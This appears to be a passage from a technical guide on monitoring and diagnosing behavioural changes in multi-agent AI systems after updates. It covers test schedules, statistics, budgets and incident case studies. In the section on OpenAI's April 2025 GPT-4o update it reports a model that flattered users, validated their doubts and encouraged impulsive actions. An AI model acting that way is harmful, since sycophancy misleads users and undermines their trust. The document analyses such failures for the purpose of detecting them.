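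The advice to treat each run as one observation is still right, because agents that exchange messages can pass on mistakes, and nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Suppose twelve timber agents are run together 20 times, giving 240 results. If $\rho$ were 0.5, those results would carry only about as much information as 37 independent ones, and treating all 240 as independent would give a standard error about 2.5 times too small.

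The results also suggest that testers should record which copy of an agent answered a probe, because one with two months of negotiations in its memory may differ from a fresh copy of the same version. Keeping a fresh copy of each version provides a comparison without that history.

### A plan for twelve agents

Suppose the timber network has four retailers, four suppliers and four haulage firms. Each retailer buys from two suppliers, each supplier sells to two retailers, and each supplier uses its own haulier, which also sends delivery notices to that supplier's retailers. Then only 20 of the 66 pairs exchange messages and only 8 of the 220 triples handle an order together, so there are far fewer combinations to test.

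Once a month, every agent answers the same 100 probes 20 times each. About 80 are orders with questions that any of the firms should be able to answer, such as which day the timber must reach the yard. The other 20 have nothing to do with timber and serve as controls. The tester compares each agent's answers with those of its first approved version, its previous version and the partners it deals with. The comparison with partners can't replace the other two, because the gaps between partners may shrink while every agent drifts, for example if the underlying models are converging.

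A few one-word questions can show whether a provider has replaced the model behind an agent. With two answers to each of 20 selected questions, *Forty Questions* (2026) identified the right model 95.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for 20 random questions. The selected questions will probably have a smaller advantage on models that weren't used to choose them. An agent's instructions may affect its answers, so the tester should first record the unchanged agent's replies.

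After each update, the new version completes a pair trial of 100 orders with each partner it actually deals with. This takes 40 trials a month instead of 132. With 100 conversations before the update and 100 after, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to about 83%.

**Trials with three or more agents.** Once a month, the retailer, supplier and haulier in each of the eight chains process 50 orders together. This can reveal conflicts that loop through all three agents, which pair trials miss. Once a quarter, all twelve agents work through 24 orders in a simulated week with shared limits, such as the number of trucks. The tester runs this week 20 times from the same saved starting point and counts each run as one observation.

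If all the firms will cooperate after every update, the tester can replace the pair trials with trials of complete chains. Each agent belongs to two chains, so this would take 24 trials a month and cover every pair of agents that deal with each other. But a pair trial needs only two firms, and its result shows more directly which connection has failed.

### Correcting for many tests

Each month, this plan produces 24 comparisons of agents with their own past, 20 comparisons between partners, 40 pair trials, 8 chain trials and one group test, for a total of 93 tests. At a 5% false alarm rate, between four and five tests would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test would then need a p-value below about 0.0005 to raise an alarm, and the smallest change it could reliably detect would be about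 one and a half times as large as it would be without the correction.

Testing in two stages loses less. The tester treats any p-value below 5% as a reason to test again with fresh answers, and reports a change only if the second p-value is below 1%. If nothing has changed, the expected number of confirmed false alarms is

$$93 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.05$$

a month, or about one every 21 months. Because few tests reach the second stage, it can use several times as many answers. Both sides of the second comparison must be fresh, since an unlucky set of stored answers could otherwise cause both alarms. If an old version is no longer available, the tester needs a reserve of its answers that the first stage never uses.

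A betting test can run continuously alongside this schedule for the few behaviours too important to check only once a month. It needs its own share of the false alarm allowance.

### A monthly budget

The prices below are assumptions, and real ones depend on the model and the length of the messages.

| Check | Amount per month | Assumed unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common probes | 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 answers | 1p | £240 |
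| Identity check | 12 × 20 × 2 = 480 one-word answers | 0.1p | under £1 |
| Pair trials | 40 × 100 = 4,000 conversations | 30p | £1,200 |
| Chain trials | 8 × 50 = 400 orders | 60p | £240 |
| Full-group runs | a third of 20 × 24 orders = 160 orders | 60p | £96 |
| Second-stage tests | about 1,500 conversations | 30p | £450 |
| Total | | | about £2,230 |

At the same prices, testing every pair after every update would cost £3,960, and running 50 orders for each of the 220 triples would cost another £6,600. Somebody also has to read some of the conversations, because an order can be completed on bad terms. Reading 100 transcripts at five minutes each takes about eight hours, which may well cost the firms more than the probes do.

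If the firms have to cut the budget, they can save the most on the pair trials. When an update changes neither a system's answers to the common probes nor the wording of its messages, they could run a shorter trial of 30 orders, although that would reveal only a severe failure. They should cut the common probes last, since nobody can later collect answers from a version that no longer exists.

### What the plan would still miss

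A single trial would usually miss a small decline in how well two systems work together, such as a fall in their success rate from 95% to 90%. The full-group runs are even less sensitive. If none of the 20 simulated weeks ends in failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%.

The quarterly full-group run also tests only one of the 36 combinations of versions that go into service each quarter when twelve firms each update once a month on different days. A conflict among agents from several chains could appear in one combination and disappear in the next without any test covering it. The firms could reduce this risk by agreeing on a common update day, which would leave three combinations per quarter, but they would have to delay urgent fixes or make exceptions for them.

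Probes miss subjects they don't cover, and reading live messages can partly fill that gap. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) followed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for two months through scheduled readings, without sending any probes. Each reading sorted the posts by age into three layers and measured how their content changed. Much of the similarity between readings disappeared within several hours. If the timber firms' messages vary as quickly, one reading a month would mostly pick up ordinary variation, so the tester would have to average many readings. Even then, a change in the messages could come from the orders instead of the agents. Live messages are therefore most useful for finding subjects to include in the next set of probes.

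## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding what to do

Suppose a pair trial raises an alarm because the retailer's and supplier's agents now complete only 80% of their orders successfully, compared with 95% before. The trial doesn't reveal which agent is responsible, or whether the fault lies with either of them. A tester can find out in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Repeat the test with fresh orders and fresh answers.
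2. Check the grader and the rest of the testing software.
3. Find out which systems have changed.
4. Put old components back, one at a time to begin with, until the old behaviour returns.

### Checking that the change is real

Repeating the test guards against a false alarm and gives a better estimate of the size of the change. The first result tends to overstate the change, because an unusually bad sample is more likely to set off an alarm.

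A repeat test is comparable with the first only if it uses the same kind of tasks. In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026), the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop seemed to come from a single invented answer.

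The tester can check the testing software by running the stored reference versions through the current pipeline. If the old pair of agents now also scores 80%, the cause is probably the orders, the grader or the code that reads the answers. Regrading stored answers then shows whether the grader has drifted.

The tester should also confirm which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5 in which the model flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through the task. Only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Some evaluators included Opus's answers in Fable's score, so the score measured a mixture of the two models.

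Next, each firm compares its agent's answers to the common probes with that agent's own stored answers. Transcripts of failed orders also help, but the agent that makes the visible mistake may not be the one that changed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems to test automatic methods of finding the responsible agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error causes the failure. If the retailer's updated agent writes "deadline" and means the arrival date, the first step that looks wrong may be the supplier's booking, although the supplier's agent is behaving as it always has. Comparing a failed conversation with an older, successful one about the same order makes it easier to see which agent changed.

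### Swapping components back

Suppose the retailer's agent is the one that changed, with a new model, new instructions and a rewritten memory. Each of the three can be old or new, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations. The table gives the share of successful orders in two hypothetical cases.

| Model | Instructions | Memory | Harm needs new model and new instructions | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
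| old | old | old | 95% | 95% |
| new | old | old | 95% | 80% |
| old | new | old | 95% | 80% |
| old | old | new | 95% | 95% |
| new | new | old | 80% | 80% |
| new | old | new | 95% | 80% |
| old | new | new | 95% | 80% |
| new | new | new | 80% | 80% |

When the harm requires both the new model and the new instructions, adding each of the three changes separately to the old agent makes them all look harmless. Removing them one at a time from the new agent identifies the two responsible, because restoring either the old model or the old instructions brings success back to 95%. When either of those two changes is enough to cause the harm, removing one change at a time never helps, so the tester could wrongly clear all three. In that case, adding one at a time to the old agent identifies both harmful changes.

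Testers can add each change alone to the original setup, and also remove each one alone from the fully updated setup. With three changes, these tests and a test of each starting setup cover all eight combinations. With ten changes, this approach takes 22 tests instead of 1,024, but it can still fail to find the cause. If changes A and B together cause the harm, and so do C and D together, adding any one change won't cause it and removing any one won't stop it.

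Real agents have such interactions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) measured all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language that a computer can check. A search tool raised the share of faithful translations from 19.75% to 33% when it was the only tool, but only from 61.25% to 62% when the agent also had feedback from Lean's compiler. Someone who tested search only alongside compiler feedback would conclude that it has little effect. The agent without tools had only one attempt, which may explain part of the larger gain.

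The effect of an instruction can also depend on the model. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. On a question-answering benchmark, telling a tool-using agent to review its own work lowered its score by 0.072 on a small Llama model and raised it by 0.072 on a larger one, based on one run of each. Over ten runs on the small model, the loss was 0.04. An instruction that helped the retailer's old model could therefore hurt the new one. But the sum of the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation between combinations on the small model, so single swaps are still a sensible first step.

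When there are many changes, the tester can swap them in groups. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, calls this delta debugging. Suppose there are eight changes, and the failure needs both change 3 and change 6. The search tests changes 1–4 alone and then 5–8 alone. Both pass, so the cause must include something from each half. The search then keeps 5–8 in place while dividing up 1–4, and keeps 1–4 in place while dividing up 5–8. This takes seven tests, compared with 256 for testing every combination. An extended version found one harmful change among 178,000 changed lines of a debugging tool within a few hours.

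The method assumes that the same combination of changes always gives the same test result. With language models, every test has its own chance error. Of the seven tests in the example, three should fail and four should pass. At 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that all seven give the right result is

$$0.8^3 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.42$$

so the search would usually take a wrong turn somewhere. Larger tests solve this. With 200 orders per test and a cut-off halfway between 80% and 95%, each result would be wrong less than 1% of the time, at a total cost of 1,400 orders.

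Some combinations may not run at all, for example if the new instructions refer to a tool that the old software lacks. Changes that depend on each other should therefore be switched together. Trying recent changes first also helps. In three large software systems, *BISCEPTER* (2026) found that half of all bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes, and that searching the more likely changes first saved about a quarter of the tests. We don't know whether updates to AI agents follow the same pattern, and a slow monitor may raise its alarm long after the harmful change.

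### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's testing did not prevent this.

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

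The combined model did well on most offline evaluations, which use stored prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to launch the model based on the positive results from users.

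By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI tested the changes both individually and together, but without a measure of the behaviour that went wrong. Its A/B tests were also weak because they relied partly on users' approval, as did the new training reward, so a model that learned to please users would tend to score well on both. A test is more informative when it measures something that the update was not trying to improve. For example, the retailer should not judge an agent trained on suppliers' ratings by asking suppliers whether they like it.

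The evidence for an interaction between the changes is weaker. OpenAI says that they "may have played a part" when combined, but it reports no results with individual changes removed, so one change could have caused most of the problem. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

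In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, none of which changed the model's weights.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | less intelligent work, according to users |
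| Deletion of old reasoning in sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | a 3% drop on one evaluation |

The first two changes overlapped for nearly two weeks. Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

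The reasons differ between changes. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, and the company judged that a good trade, but users disagreed. In this case the measurement was roughly right, but the company's tolerance for worse results was too high.

The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning. Finding the cause took over a week.

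The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,800 independent answers from each version. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time can find this kind of harm.

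The timber firms should test the exact version they have deployed, and their tests should include interrupted work, such as an order that waits overnight for approval. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version, and it runs broad evaluations for each model whenever the instructions change.

The postmortem may not explain every complaint. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis of 6,852 session files, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. It found that Claude Code used to read several files before editing but began editing sooner in late February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users. He also mentioned that in early February Opus 4.6 had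 started setting its own amount of reasoning, which the postmortem does not list as a cause. Laurenzo's logs are not conclusive, since the work itself may have changed, but they recorded how the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded, which gave Anthropic something specific to investigate.

### Version records

Nobody can put an old component back without knowing what it was. For every test, and ideally every live order, the firms should record:

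- the model that produced each answer, and the company hosting it
- the full instructions, the tool descriptions and the version of the surrounding software
- settings such as temperature, reasoning effort and how much history the agent keeps
- a copy of the agent's memory and of any data it retrieved
- any experiment or user group that the session belonged to
- the versions of the partners' agents
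- the probes, the grader and the code that extracts the answers
- the time of each answer and each change

A provider needs more than this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the software and servers that ran its models. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic knew complaints were growing but did not immediately connect them with that change.

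An overall average would hardly have changed while the error affected only 0.8% of requests. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users had a much worse experience than average. Customers usually can't see which server answered, but if they keep each session's results and exact times, they can still show the provider when the trouble started and whether it was concentrated in certain sessions.

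### Learning what an updated agent does now

Finding the component that caused a change doesn't reveal everything the agent now does differently. The tester could examine the whole agent again, but most of its behaviour may be unchanged. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, developed a method that focuses on the parts that have probably changed.

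Their example is a rover that used to collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half charged. After an update, it does so only with a full battery. The tester has a description of the old rover that lists, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. The method then works as follows:

1. The tester watches the new agent perform a few actions and marks every entry in the description that they contradict.
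2. If the agent takes more steps than the old description says it needs, the tester also marks the entries for the first action that differs. This can reveal a lost ability, which successful actions alone would not show. It works only if the agent always chooses the shortest plan.
3. For each marked entry, the tester asks what would happen if the agent carried out certain actions from a certain starting point. A simulator gives the answer, and the tester rules out the possibilities that don't fit.

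Nayyar and colleagues tested this on six standard planning problems and compared it with an earlier method that learns a model of the agent from scratch. The table covers three of these problems, in which half the entries had changed, and gives the number of questions each method needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Problem | Entries in the description | From scratch | Differential assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
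| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

The number of questions rose with the amount of drift, so the saving is greatest after small updates. Accuracy also fell, because the method only checks entries that there is reason to suspect. When every entry had changed, the researchers could guarantee only that at least half of the new description was correct, whereas learning from scratch eventually gave a fully correct one. They did not determine how much drift makes it better to start again.

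The method assumes that the agent always responds in the same way and that the tester can see everything relevant, so it does not transfer directly to language models, but testers can still question only the suspect parts. Suppose the retailer's agent used to ask for approval above £5,000, and the new threshold could be anywhere up to £20,000. By halving the range with each test order, the tester can find the new threshold to the nearest £100 in eight orders, or 80 answers if each order runs ten times. Model diffing agents can look for changes that no existing description covers.

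### Choosing a response

The firms don't have to know the cause before they act. At 2,000 orders a month, a fall in the success rate from 95% to 80% means about ten more failed orders a day. It makes sense to save the failing version and its records, limit the damage and then investigate.

| Response | Most suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | the old version is available and the harm is serious | improvements disappear too |
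| Pin the current version | it works and a later update is suspect | fixes don't arrive, and the provider may retire it |
| Restrict joint use | the agents fail only in certain combinations or tasks | someone must enforce the restriction |
| Repair | the cause is clear | the repair is another update and may cause new problems |
| Accept | the change is harmless or an improvement | small changes can add up |

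**Rolling back** the update is often the safest first response, even without proof. In 2025, Anthropic reversed a suspect change on Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the bug there. Restoring the old model may not be enough if the agent has stored its mistakes. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that correcting the faulty memories worked better than correcting only the follow-up questions that the errors had affected, and that doing both nearly eliminated the remaining errors. The retailer should therefore also restore a copy of the agent's memory from before the update.

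A partial rollback would send only some requests to the old version, but choosing which ones is difficult. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates and found no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that reliably predicted which answers would get worse. If the retailer's tests show that only urgent orders are handled worse, it could more easily choose by type of order and send just those to the old version.

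If the retailer's and supplier's new versions fail only when used together, one firm can keep its update while the other delays its own. The firms could also let both new versions place orders but require a person to confirm the dates.

Adding an instruction is a quick repair, but it may only hide the fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a token-selection error, which also happened to hide a deeper bug. That bug appeared in August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of the original error. Engineers should record why they added a temporary repair and write a test to run before anyone removes it.

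### When every accepted change becomes the new baseline

If the tester keeps the old baseline after accepting a change, the same alarm will sound at every test. Resetting the baseline stops the repeated alarms but allows bio-creep, even when a person approves every change. For example, if a person accepts six 3-point changes in the same direction and resets the baseline after each one, the agent has moved 18 points, although no alarm showed more than 3.

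OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless drift that the company accepted at first and that later grew. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI measured the rise but did not find it especially alarming. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the cause.

Sorting the answers by user setting gave the first clue. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI then found that the reward used to train this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures, and that the habit had spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction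 to its coding agent to suppress it. Nobody can investigate every odd word, but investigating at the first measured rise might have avoided this extra work.

The tester can reset the baseline for the next alarm and still compare new versions with the first approved version. This second comparison should have a larger limit so that accepted changes don't trigger it every time. With a limit of 8 points, a third 3-point change would bring the total to 9 and trigger a full review. The reviewer should then decide whether the total change is acceptable, without counting the earlier approvals as evidence that it is.
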